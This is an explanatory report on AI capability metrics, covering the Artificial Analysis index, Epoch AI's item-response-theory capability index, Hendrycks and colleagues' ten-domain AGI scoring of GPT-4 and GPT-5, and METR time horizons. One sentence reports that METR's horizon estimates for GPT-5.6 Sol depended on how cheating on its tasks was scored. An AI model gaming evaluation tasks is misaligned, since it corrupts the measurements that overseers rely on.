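These five components account for about 5 of the 6 points. The largest contribution comes from a component with a weight of 5%, which rewards a model for admitting that it doesn't know instead of making up an answer. Astra's hallucination rate on it was 51%, down from 92% for Sol. That improvement is valuable to users, but people who hear that a model gained 6 points in "intelligence" probably don't expect a third of the gain to come from fewer made-up answers.

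Models with tied combined scores can also differ on individual tests. Fable 5.1 did better on AA-Briefcase and on SciCode, a test of scientific programming, while Astra did better on Terminal-Bench and office automation. Astra would have led if command-line work had been given somewhat more weight.

Some components produce ratings instead of percentages. For part of the grading on AA-Briefcase, language models compare two submissions and choose the better one. The results go into an Elo rating, the kind used to rank chess players. Astra leads Sol by about 90 points on this test, which under the usual Elo formula means winning roughly 63% of comparisons. To fit such ratings into an average, Artificial Analysis now subtracts 500, divides by 2,000 and limits the result to between 0 and 1. A 90-point lead becomes 4.5 percentage points and, at a weight of 15%, about 0.7 points on the index. The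 data don't determine the right divisor, and dividing by 1,000 instead would have doubled the lead's effect on the index.

Artificial Analysis freezes each model's converted rating when the model joins the index, so later releases don't change it. Version 5.0.1 of the index has nine evaluations in four equally weighted categories: knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge. It mostly covers English text. The company reports visual reasoning and other languages separately, so a gain in either could leave the index unchanged.

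### From a score to a capability

A weighted average can't show whether 60% on a hard test is better than 85% on an easy one. Item response theory, the statistical method exam boards use to compare students who sat different exams, estimates each test's difficulty and each test-taker's ability together. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to language models, and Epoch AI uses it for the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

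Each model gets a capability, *C*, and each benchmark a difficulty, *D*, on the same scale. The method assumes that a model's expected score depends on the gap between them, *C* − *D*. The score can't rise in a straight line with this gap, because it has to stay between 0% and 100%. The odds of a correct answer, *p*/(1−*p*), can be any positive number: a score of 50% corresponds to odds of 1, 80% to odds of 4, and 99% to odds of 99. The natural logarithm of the odds can be any number, positive or negative, and is 0 at a score of 50%. The method assumes that this logarithm rises in a straight line with the gap:

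ln(*p*/(1−*p*)) = α(*C* − *D*)

The slope, α, is how quickly scores on that benchmark respond to capability. Each extra point of capability multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e^α. Solving for *p* gives the formula for the index:

score = σ(α(*C* − *D*)) = 1/(1 + e^(−α(*C* − *D*)))

Here σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve. When capability equals difficulty, the expected score is 50%. The curve is flat near 0% far below that point and near 100% far above it, so the test can distinguish models only in between.

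Take two tests with a slope of 0.1 and three models with capabilities of 126, 150 and 174. The formula predicts these scores:

| | Capability 126 | Capability 150 | Capability 174 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test of difficulty 130 | 40% | 88% | 99% |
| Test of difficulty 150 | 8% | 50% | 92% |

Capability rises by 24 points at each of the two steps. Each step adds 42 percentage points to the score on the harder test. On the easier test, the first step adds 48 percentage points and the second adds 11, so on that test alone, progress would seem to have slowed sharply when it was steady.

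Slopes vary widely between real benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two that both have a difficulty of 145.4. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, has a slope of 0.08, and ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21. A model needs to gain about 35 ECI points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but only about 13 on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI therefore separates models near its difficulty very well but quickly stops being informative for models further away. By the formula, a model at 160 would score about 96% on ARC-AGI and 76% on WeirdML.

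To find a model's capability from its score, the formula has to run in reverse:

*C* = *D* + ln(*p*/(1−*p*))/α

With a slope of 0.1, going from 50% to 60% on a test raises the estimate by about 4 points, while going from 98% to 99% raises it by about 7. On a 100-question test, one more correct answer near the top therefore raises the estimate more than ten do in the middle, and the answer key for that one question may be wrong.

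Epoch AI's method reduces this problem by treating each score as noisy. Epoch AI models the noise as largest at 50% and shrinking towards 0% and 100%, like the standard error of a test score. But the curve relating capability to score is so flat at the ends that even a little noise there corresponds to a wide range of capabilities, so extreme scores count for less in the estimate. Scores also count for more on benchmarks with steep slopes and little noise. The weights therefore come mainly from the data, whereas Artificial Analysis chooses its own.

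Epoch AI includes a model in the index only if at least four of its scores are between 10% and 90%. A very strong model might fail this rule if its developers reported only saturated tests, so the index needs a steady supply of hard benchmarks.

The formula works poorly on tests where no model can get a perfect score. If faulty questions limit everyone to 90% on a test of difficulty 130 with a slope of 0.1, any model that reaches the limit will get a capability estimate of about 152 from that test, however capable it is. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that errors in the questions can cause such a plateau. Multiple-choice tests have the opposite problem because guessing keeps scores well above zero.

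### Linking models that never took the same test

The method's main advantage is that it can compare two models that have no benchmark in common, as long as other models connect them. Suppose an old model took only an easy test and scored 40%, and a new model took only a hard test and scored 92%. A third model took both and scored 88% on the easy test and 50% on the hard one. With a slope of 0.1 on both tests, the calculation goes like this:

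1. The third model's 88% puts it 20 points above the easy test's difficulty, and its 50% puts it exactly at the hard test's difficulty. The hard test is therefore 20 points harder.
2. The old model's 40% puts it 4 points below the easy test, and so 24 points below the hard one.
3. The new model's 92% puts it 24 points above the hard test.
4. The new model is therefore 48 points more capable than the old one.

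An error in the third model's scores changes the estimated gap between the other two. If the third model had scored 84% on the easy test by bad luck, the estimate would be 45 points. If the easy test's questions had leaked into its training data and raised its score to 95%, the estimate would be 58. With many connecting models, such errors partly cancel out, but errors from leaks cancel less because leaks tend to raise scores on old tests.

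The real calculation estimates every capability, difficulty and slope at once. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs, and left out models with three or fewer scores. They searched for the values that brought the predicted scores closest to the actual ones. Epoch AI now uses a Bayesian version, which finds a range of plausible values for each model, and publishes the average with a 90% interval.

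This handles missing scores better than skipping them does, because a high score on easy tests no longer looks like a high score on hard ones. It doesn't help if a developer publishes only favorable results. Epoch AI's *FAQ* acknowledges that this could bias the index. Epoch AI's own tests and the independent leaderboards reduce the bias, because their results appear whether they are good or bad.

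### What a point on the scale means

The predicted scores would stay the same if 10 were added to every capability and difficulty, or if every capability and difficulty were doubled and every slope halved. The data can't determine where zero is on the scale or how large a point is, so evaluators have to choose both. Ho and colleagues set the difficulty of WinoGrande, an old test of common sense, to zero, which gave GPT-5 a capability of 2.65. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

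If one accepts the curve that produced this scale, it makes sense to say that the gap between two versions is half the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. GPT-5's score of 150 is about 15% higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 130, but that doesn't make GPT-5 15% more capable, just as a day at 20°C isn't twice as hot as one at 10°C.

The two anchor models have no interval, because their values are fixed by definition. Every other model's interval describes its position relative to the anchors, and it can be wide. One table from Epoch AI gives the December 2024 version of Gemini 2.0 Flash a score of 135.2 (range 124.3 to 136.9) and the February 2025 version 135.8 (range 132.7 to 137.6). The newer version's score is higher, but the ranges overlap too much to tell whether it was better. The ranges for GPT-4.5 and the October 2024 Claude 3.5 Sonnet also overlap, although their scores are more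 than 3 points apart.

Published values also change as new results come in, even for models that nobody has retested, because every estimate depends on all the others. Estimates for the newest and hardest benchmarks are particularly unstable. Until some models do reasonably well on a benchmark, all its scores lie on the flat part of the curve, and Ho and colleagues think this makes the benchmark look harder than it is. Comparisons between two versions should use values taken from the same edition of the index on the same day.

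Despite these limits, a single number predicts a good deal. Ho and colleagues tested how well the index predicts METR's time horizons by fitting a line on about 60% of the models and checking it on the rest. The index explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon. The median for the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data was 62%, and SWE-bench Verified predicted worse than guessing the average for every model. FrontierMath reached 97%, but on only about ten models, and a high figure is easier to get with so few.

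### One ability or several

The formula gives each model a single capability value, which implies that the model with the higher value is expected to do better on every test. Benchmark results fit this surprisingly well. Epoch AI compared how 17 benchmarks ranked the models they had in common and found a median correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for those in different categories, so a model that does well at science questions usually does well at coding too.

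Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* examined what the single number leaves out. It used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of benchmarks that accounts for as much of the variance between models as possible, then the combination that accounts for as much as possible of the remaining variance, and so on. The first combination accounted for about half of the variance. It seems to measure general capability, because every benchmark listed has a positive weight, from 0.30 for GPQA Diamond to 0.19 for FrontierMath Tier 4.

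The next combination was barely larger than one would expect from random data. It gave positive weights to tests in which a model operates a computer or works as an agent, and negative weights to tests of video, visual physics and very hard mathematics. The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Claude, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI, so Epoch AI named it "Claudiness". Ho and colleagues found a similar pattern in the scores that their formula predicted badly. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which uses images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse.

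Most models had no scores on most of the tests, so the analysis estimated each missing score from the five most similar cases. This may make the data look more one-dimensional than they are, because an estimated score can't differ much from the scores it was based on.

The strong general pattern has two explanations. In what the Claudiness post calls the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on very different tasks, so a developer who improves it improves everything. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on all of them at once because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both. In the deep world, a version with a higher index should also be better at tasks that nobody has tested, whereas in the contingent world it is only likely to be better at the kinds of task its developer worked on.

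The post takes Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic's focus on coding agents did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. It suggests testing models on an unusual benchmark that no developer has trained for, to see whether the scores follow the general pattern. This is hard because outsiders don't know what is in the training data, and benchmarks on which the best models do badly attract more attention than others.

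The single scale fits people much less well than it fits models. Most people solve nearly all ARC-AGI puzzles but do little better than guessing on GPQA, and many models show the reverse. No single capability value can produce both results. The index's four-axis model estimates four abilities instead: fluid intelligence (mostly abstract puzzles), scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic work, and performance on older question-answering tests. It predicted held-out scores much better than the one-dimensional version did.

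It also needed extra assumptions, because its data contained only 6% of the possible scores and repeated runs of the calculation without them produced different sets of abilities. The makers had to assume that an expert is at least as good as a generalist on every ability, and that a new release in a model family tends to be better than the one before. The assumption about releases is awkward for comparing versions, because it builds part of the answer into the calculation. Even with these assumptions, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently, although the results for the best models did not change. One dimension may be too few to be accurate, but four may be too many to estimate reliably from so few scores.

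As a compromise, Epoch AI also publishes separate indexes for mathematics, software engineering and hacking, scaled to match the general one. According to Epoch AI, a model that scores 160 in mathematics and 155 overall does as well on mathematics tests as expected of a model with a general score of 160. If a new version gained 8 points in software engineering and none in mathematics, the separate indexes would show the difference, while the general index would show a moderate gain.

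### Whether the steps are equal

Epoch AI describes the ECI scale as linear, meaning that a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that nothing in the data supports this. It compares the ECI to IQ, where the gap between 85 and 100 equals the gap between 130 and 145 only because psychologists fit scores to a bell curve by convention. Equal gaps on the ECI likewise result from Epoch's use of a logistic curve.

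The other standard curve in item response theory comes from the normal distribution and has thinner tails. A rise from 92% to 99% on a test counts for 88% as much as a rise from 50% to 92% with the logistic curve, but only 66% as much with the normal curve. The two curves are so similar over most of their range that it is hard to tell from benchmark scores which one fits better. Switching from one to the other would barely change the ranking of the models, but it would change the size of the gains, especially among the best models.

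The essay presents this as a fairly small problem, because the index correlates at about 0.97 with the models' simple rank order, so the curve hardly affects the broad picture. Its more serious objection is that the benchmarks change along with the models they measure, because benchmark makers design tests to separate the models of the day and evaluators stop running the tests that no longer do. The formula can correct for changes in difficulty and slope only if every benchmark's curve has the same basic shape, which the essay treats as doubtful.

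The mix of abilities tested can also shift. Many benchmarks released since 2024 test mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which are the strengths of the reasoning models that arrived at about the same time. By the essay's estimate, these newer benchmarks have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as those of older ones. Some of the apparent jump in capability may therefore come from tests that suit newer models better, though the evidence is, by the essay's own account, far from conclusive.

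An evaluator with access to both versions can avoid much of this by running them on the same recent benchmarks and listing each gain separately. If the new version scores higher on nearly all of them, any reasonable weighting will put it ahead, and the choice of index affects only the size of the lead. If the results are mixed, the evaluator can recompute the average under several sets of weights. If different weights put different versions ahead, the lead depends on the weights as much as on the models. The statistical scale is most useful when the versions are years apart and no single benchmark could have measured both.

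## A worked comparison of GPT-4 and GPT-5 across ten human abilities

*A Definition of AGI*, published by Hendrycks and colleagues in October 2025, lists GPT-5's gain over GPT-4 in each ability before adding up a total. The paper defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that at least matches a well-educated adult in the range and level of its mental abilities, and it scores the two models to show how far the technology was from that. The comparison covers memory, hearing and speed as well as the reading, reasoning, mathematics and vision that most benchmarks test.

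### Ten abilities borrowed from human testing

The list of abilities comes from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll (CHC) theory. The theory is based on factor analysis, which looks for groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well. It has three levels, with general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and visual processing in the middle, and dozens of narrow abilities, such as judging a rhythm, at the bottom. Since the late 1990s, nearly all the major intelligence tests given to one person at a time have followed the theory, explicitly or not. Kevin McGrew, who helped develop it, co-wrote the paper.

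Hendrycks and colleagues turned the broad abilities into ten domains worth 10 points each and divided each domain into subtests worth one to four points. Some domains match the theory only loosely. The speed domain, for example, merges three CHC abilities, and the general knowledge domain merges two.

They adapted the tests in three ways. They used some human tests almost unchanged, such as the American AP exams for advanced school courses. For other abilities they used an AI benchmark and set a pass mark. Where neither was suitable, they wrote example tasks and let the tester judge the answers. For example, a tester might play the opening of "White Christmas" and ask for the next word. The abilities are described by tasks, so testers can replace a benchmark that has leaked or become too easy.

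| Domain | What the tests ask for | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, social science, history, culture | 8 | 9 | +1 |
| Reading and writing | Letters, comprehension, essays, proofreading | 6 | 10 | +4 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 | +6 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | New problems that need little prior knowledge | 0 | 7 | +7 |
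| Working memory | Holding and changing information during a task | 2 | 4 | +2 |
| Long-term memory storage | Learning something and recalling it days later | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Producing ideas quickly, not making up facts | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Visual processing | Understanding and making images and video | 0 | 4 | +4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm and music | 0 | 6 | +6 |
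| Speed | Simple tasks against the clock | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** | **+30** |

### Where the 30 points came from

Reading and writing has one point for questions about letters and words, such as how many r's there are in "raspberry", and three points each for comprehension, writing and English usage. For document-level comprehension, Hendrycks and colleagues require a score above 55% on LongBench v2, slightly more than its human reviewers scored, and a hallucination rate below 1% on another test. For writing, they require an essay mark of at least 4 out of 6 on the GRE, an American graduate admissions exam. Usage includes finding typos planted in a long document.

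GPT-4 already had all three points for writing, so the battery can't measure whether GPT-5 writes better essays. GPT-5 gained one point for letters, one for comprehension and two for usage. Hendrycks and colleagues attribute the points GPT-4 lost to its difficulty with the letters inside tokens, its small context window and its imprecise working memory. The measured gain therefore comes from reading text more accurately.

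In mathematics, arithmetic, algebra, geometry, probability and calculus are worth two points each, one for basic problems and one for harder ones. A score above 95% on GSM8K, a set of simple word problems, earns both arithmetic points. For algebra and geometry, the model needs more than 90% and 95% on those parts of MATH. Probability and calculus have sample questions but no numerical pass mark. GPT-4 earned full marks for arithmetic, half marks for algebra and probability, and nothing for geometry or calculus. GPT-5 earned full marks in all five areas, so geometry and calculus account for four of the six points gained.

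GPT-5 therefore got the maximum score in mathematics, so even Claude Fable 5, which is far ahead of it on FrontierMath, could not score higher here.

The largest gain was in on-the-spot reasoning:

| Subtest | Task | Pass mark | Points available | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deduction | Find what must follow from a set of statements | 86% on LogiQA 2.0, the human level | 2 | 0 | 2 |
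| Induction | Complete patterns of shapes, once from pictures and once from descriptions | For each form, 1 point from the 50th percentile of people and 2 from the 90th | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Theory of mind | Work out what another person knows or believes | 87.5% on FANToM and 85.4% on ToMBench, the human levels | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Planning | Fit a trip to several cities around fixed dates, for example | 90% on each of two planning benchmarks | 1 | 0 | 1 |
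| Adaptation | Sort cards by a hidden rule that changes without warning | Fewer than 15 errors on the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The induction subtest uses Raven's Progressive Matrices. GPT-5 probably earned its two points on the written descriptions, the format in which Khoja and Hiscott found top models much stronger.

GPT-4's zero is hard to interpret because a model that falls just short of every threshold gets the same score as one that guesses, and the paper gives the points without the underlying percentages. GPT-5 is certainly better at reasoning, but the rise from 0 to 7 doesn't show how much better, because it only counts the thresholds GPT-5 crossed.

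Visual processing has four points for perception, three for generating images and video, two for visual reasoning and one for spatial scanning, which includes mazes and finding Waldo in a crowd. A model earns two points for perception if it is proficient at one of five tasks and four if it is proficient at all five. Proficiency means scoring, for example, 85% on ImageNet, where the model names the object in a photograph, or 85% on IntPhys 2, which tests whether it can tell if events in a video are physically possible. For visual reasoning, the model needs more than 80% on each of SPACE, SpatialViz-Bench, ERQA, CharXiv (reading charts) and ClockBench (reading clocks).

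GPT-5 earned two points for perception and two for generation. It earned none for visual reasoning, although it did much better than GPT-4o on both SPACE and ERQA. The battery would therefore have shown no progress on this subtest between the two models.

In auditory processing, speech recognition is worth four points. The model has to get below the human word error rate (roughly the share of words transcribed wrong), which is 5.83% for clean recordings and 12.69% for noisy ones. Voice is worth three points, two for natural-sounding speech and one for keeping up a conversation without long delays or interruptions, and the tester judges both by ear. Phonetic coding (such as judging whether "tref" and "gref" rhyme), rhythm and musical judgment are worth one point each. GPT-5 earned all four points for speech recognition and two for voice.

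GPT-5 gained its remaining three points on culture, visual working memory and memory across senses. At least 12 of the 30 points came from the visual and auditory domains and from working-memory tasks with pictures or sound. Hendrycks and colleagues gave the 2023 version of GPT-4 no credit for vision or hearing. GPT-4o, released between GPT-4 and GPT-5, could already process images and sound, so a comparison starting from GPT-4o would have shown a much smaller gain.

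### 57% or 58%, and a zero for memory

The better figure for GPT-5's total is 57%, though some accounts give 58%. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #64* used 58% when it introduced the paper, as did an early critique, Fourati's *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025). But Khoja, one of the paper's authors, was using 57% by October 22, and the December 2025 version of the paper also gives 57%. The authors most likely took a point off one subtest soon after the first release. The subtest scores reproduced in Fourati's appendix add up to 57% with the paper's weights.

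Long-term memory storage is the only domain in which both models scored zero. All of its tests take place in a different session from the one in which the tester presented the material. A model might read a 3,000-word story and, after 48 hours' worth of other experiences, answer questions about its plot. It might have to repeat a phone number after the same delay, or recall at least 90% of a list of words, with no more than 10% of its answers being words that weren't on the list. In other tasks, it must still follow a user's style preferences a week later.

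GPT-4 and GPT-5 fail to remember across sessions because their developers freeze them after training. A model can use whatever is in its context window, but it loses that text when a new session starts. Hendrycks and colleagues describe long context windows as a workaround that can look like memory within one session, so they require a second session. They also rule out external tools and regard searching stored documents as another workaround.

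That rule matters for later versions because a developer could let a model save notes and load them into the next session, and the paper doesn't settle whether such notes are part of the model or an external tool. ARC Prize faced a similar problem with GPT-6 Astra and published one score with the developer's memory features and one without. An evaluator using this battery could also report both scores.

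### Weights and thresholds

GPT-5 scored at least as high as GPT-4 in every domain, so GPT-4 could not come out ahead under any weighting, but the size of the gain depends heavily on the weights. The gain would be 70 points if only reasoning counted, and zero if only speed and the two long-term memory domains counted. On the four domains closest to ordinary language-model benchmarks (knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, and reasoning), GPT-4 scored 45% and GPT-5 scored 90%. On the other six, GPT-4 scored 15% and GPT-5 scored 35%.

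Hendrycks and colleagues chose equal weights to reward breadth, but they accept that other weights could be reasonable. In people, fluid reasoning strongly predicts performance on other mental tests, which would be an argument for giving it more weight. They decided against this because the relationship may not hold in AI systems.

The choice of domains also affects how much each ability counts. Software engineering, which developers have worked on heavily, has no domain of its own because the authors wanted to measure core abilities rather than economically valuable know-how. If they had kept the three speed abilities separate, as CHC theory does, speed would have counted for more and GPT-5's total would probably have been lower.

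The pass marks are harder to defend than the weights. Those for deduction, theory of mind and speech recognition come from measured human performance, but many of the others are round numbers such as 80%, 85% and 90%. Some are also well above what a typical adult could manage. Full marks for induction, for example, require a score at the 90th percentile on Raven's matrices, which nine out of ten people don't reach. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that 100% describes a highly proficient person who has mastered every domain, not someone with an ordinary college degree. They don't report any person's score on the whole battery, so GPT-5's 57% is only the share of their requirements that it met. A well-educated adult might also score well below 100%.

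Pass marks also make small differences look large. Suppose a model's true accuracy on LogiQA 2.0 is 86%. It would pass on about half of its attempts, so its total could change by two points from one run to the next. The paper reports no repeated runs or error bars, so a difference of two or three points between versions would mean little. The 30-point gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5 is far too large to be due to chance.

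### Human categories and machine abilities

CHC theory gives the comparison one advantage. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which assesses rival definitions of AGI, points out that psychologists had already settled the structure of abilities, so nobody could drop an awkward domain after seeing a model's results. It distinguishes that structure from the later choices of tests, weights and who certifies the result, which Hendrycks and colleagues made specifically for AI. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) observes that AI researchers have argued about general intelligence largely without using the research on human intelligence, which already had a definition. Hendrycks and colleagues are an exception because they used CHC theory.

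It is less clear that categories found in people describe machines. The evidence for the CHC abilities is that people's scores on certain tests are correlated. Models' scores could group differently. Epoch AI's analysis of benchmark results found a general factor and a second factor that mostly separated Claude models from OpenAI's.

A test may also require a different ability from a model than from a person. Repeating a list of digits tests a person's memory, but a model still has the digits in its input. A model's reading speed depends partly on its developer's computers and how busy they are. The battery includes image generation, although the authors acknowledge that people usually need tools to turn a complicated mental picture into an image. They include it because they consider an AI's pictures a measurable sign of its imagination.

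Other critics think the battery omits something important. A LessWrong post titled *a bad definition of agi*, written a week after the paper, describes a model that made a change as instructed and, when asked later, said the change was a bad idea. The post compares this to a hairdresser who gives customers exactly the cut they request and then tells them it looks awful. It argues that models lack a quality most people have, but concedes that nobody has defined it precisely. Evaluators can't test for the quality without a definition, so the post supports caution about the total score but doesn't show how to improve it.

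### Could someone else rerun it?

Hendrycks and colleagues invite people to grade models themselves and disagree with the published scores, but the paper doesn't give enough information to repeat their comparison exactly. It identifies the older model only as GPT-4 (2023), and GPT-5 answered in "Auto" mode, in which a router selects the model that replies. The two sets of Raven's matrices are private. Many subtests rely on the tester's opinion of a voice, a drawing or a summary, and the paper doesn't publish the answers.

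The tool rules are also incomplete. The paper forbids external tools for common sense, arithmetic, working memory with text, hallucinations and long-term storage. It allows web search for current affairs, where a frozen model could not know the latest news. It gives no rule for many other subtests. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* notes that the definition also leaves open whether performance in response to a prompt is sufficient.

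Two graders could therefore reach totals several points apart for the same model. Anyone adding a newer version should regrade GPT-5 alongside it, using the same tests and tool rules, rather than compare the new total with the published 57%. Many of the named benchmarks are old and public, so the contamination checks that Hendrycks and colleagues recommend are important here.

### Penalising an uneven profile

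A plain average lets a strong domain make up for a weak one. Fourati argues that this is wrong for general intelligence, because abilities depend on one another. Reasoning needs working memory, for instance, and learning needs lasting storage. The measure he proposes uses the generalised mean. For domain scores *s*₁ to *s*ₙ between 0 and 1, it is

*M*(*p*) = ((*s*₁^*p* + … + *s*ₙ^*p*)/*n*)^(1/*p*)

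The exponent *p* sets how much uneven scores lower the mean. The mean is the ordinary average at *p* = 1, approaches the geometric mean as *p* approaches 0, and is the harmonic mean, which stays close to the lowest scores, at *p* = −1. For a system with 90% in one domain and 10% in another, these give 50%, 30% and 18%. Fourati averages the results over all values of *p* from −1 to 1 to avoid picking one.

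| | *p* = 1 | *p* = 0.5 | *p* = 0 | *p* = −0.5 | Average over all *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 27% | 16% | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| GPT-5 | 58% | 50% | 16% | 0% | 24% |

On this measure, GPT-5 is much further from the human level, but its relative gain is larger, because it scores more than three times as high as GPT-4 instead of about twice as high.

The method's weakness is how it handles the zero for long-term memory storage. If any domain is exactly zero, the geometric mean is zero too, and so is the mean for every negative *p*. Fourati avoids this by replacing zeros with a floor of 0.000001, which he says is too small to affect the other scores. But the choice of floor has a large effect on the total. On the final domain scores, which add up to 57%, his method gives about 23%, while a floor of 1% would give about 36%. A zero in this domain means that a model passed none of nine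 pass-or-fail subtests, which is too coarse a result to distinguish an ability of one in a million from one in a hundred.

The measure is also very sensitive to the weakest domain. Fourati simulated a successor identical to GPT-5 except for a score of 30% in memory storage. The change raised the plain average from 57% to 60% and his measure from about 23% to about 54%. If he is right that memory is a bottleneck, the improvement deserves some extra credit, but it is hard to believe that being this much better at recalling stories and phone numbers would more than double a model's general intelligence.

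Fourati supports his measure by comparing its totals with benchmark scores. He says GPT-5's 24% is close to its results on ARC-AGI-2 (18% for GPT-5 Pro and 10% for GPT-5 at high effort), and GPT-4's 7% is close to its score of about 6% on BIG-Bench Extra Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. This is weak evidence because he compares each model with a different benchmark, and GPT-5's benchmark scores vary so widely that almost any total would match one of them.

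Hendrycks and colleagues accept much of this objection in their paper. They compare a mind to an engine held back by its weakest parts, and warn that a system scoring 90% overall but 0% on memory storage would have a kind of amnesia. They recommend publishing the whole profile with the total. This answers the objection better than either formula does, because the ten scores show what changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5 without requiring an assumption about how far strength in one ability makes up for weakness in another.

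### Later models

In August 2026, the project page of Hendrycks and colleagues still gave totals only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. In October 2025, Khoja had estimated a 50% chance that a publicly released model would score above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. He and Hiscott expected ordinary engineering to close most of the gaps, but thought memory storage would need a breakthrough comparable to the first reasoning models.

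GPT-5 scored 57%, so later versions can gain up to 43 points. None of those points are in mathematics or in reading and writing, and only one is in general knowledge. Memory storage has the most room with 10 points, followed by speed with 7, and then working memory, memory retrieval and vision with 6 each. A new version that was far better at mathematics and software but still retained nothing between sessions could score 57% again.

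## Measuring the pace of progress over many versions

Comparing GPT-4 with GPT-5 gives the size of one gain. To estimate a rate of progress, an evaluator needs the release dates of many models and their scores on a common scale. A single benchmark rarely works because the best models score near its maximum within a year or two. METR, a nonprofit, avoids this problem by estimating time horizons, which rate models by how long the tasks they can complete take humans. Epoch AI links many benchmarks together in its capability index.

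### From task lengths to a time horizon

METR set out its method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). It combined two existing collections of software and machine-learning tasks with 66 shorter new ones, all of which a program can mark. The method has four steps:

1. Skilled people attempt each task. The geometric mean of their successful times becomes the task's length, so times of one hour and four hours give two hours. METR estimates the length of some tasks without reliable timings.
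2. The model attempts every task several times.
3. METR fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the task's length.
4. The length at which the curve crosses 50% is the model's time horizon, which METR plots against the release date.

The curve in step 3 is logistic, like the one behind Epoch AI's index, but it uses the logarithm of the task's length. For a task of length *t* and a model with horizon *h*, the chance of success is

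*p* = 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

where β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Take a model with a horizon of two hours and a β of 1. It has an 80% chance on a 30-minute task and a 20% chance on an eight-hour one, so its 80% horizon is only 30 minutes.

The method works because the time a task takes people is a good guide to its difficulty. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) reports that this time strongly predicts whether a model will succeed. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the model works, since models usually finish several times faster. Nor does it mean the model has a 50% chance on every two-hour task. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the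 rest.

### The series since GPT-4

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives METR's estimates in round figures. The last column shows how fast the horizon doubled between each model and the one above it.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Months per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | – |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes | 6.3 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours | 3.7 |
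| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 3.0 |

In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its time-horizon series, at roughly 16 hours according to Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*. METR also posted a notice that its tasks can't reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. Its June estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11 to more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored cheating, so they add no usable point to the series.

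The original paper reported a doubling time of about seven months since 2019 and a possible speedup in 2024. METR (2026) revised the estimates in January with a larger set of tasks, called Time Horizon 1.1. The doubling time was 196 days over the whole series, 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. All three figures come from the same data, and they differ because the fits that start later leave out the slower early years.

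Forecasts depend heavily on which doubling time is used. A 196-day doubling time multiplies the time horizon by about 3.6 a year, and an 89-day one by about 17. Starting from Opus 4.6's horizon of 12 hours, a forecaster would expect a horizon of roughly one working week after a year at the slower rate and five working weeks at the faster rate.

A later starting date gives a better picture of the current pace but leaves fewer models, so each one has more influence on the estimate. Lee reports that METR's interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. Measured from GPT-5's three hours, the low end implies a doubling every eight months and the high end a doubling every six weeks.

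The estimated doubling time of about four months comes from measuring the trend from 2023 onward. Ho and colleagues got four to five months by converting index scores into time horizons. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) attributes the four-month figure to METR's original plot, which actually gave seven months.

### From 6 points a year to 14

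Epoch AI fits its trend only to models that had the highest index score of their kind when they came out. It fits one line to 10 models without extended reasoning, from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, and another to 13 reasoning models, from o1-mini in September 2024 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. The first line rises by about 6 points a year and the second by about 14.

Reasoning models improved faster and also started from a higher level. On the day o1-mini came out, their trend line stood at 137.3, almost 5 points above the 132.6 for non-reasoning models.

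The two series can be checked against each other with a rule of thumb that Naam cites in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. The rule is that 5 index points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. By that rule, 14 points a year means a doubling about every four months, and 6 points a year means one every ten months.

### Testing for a break in the trend

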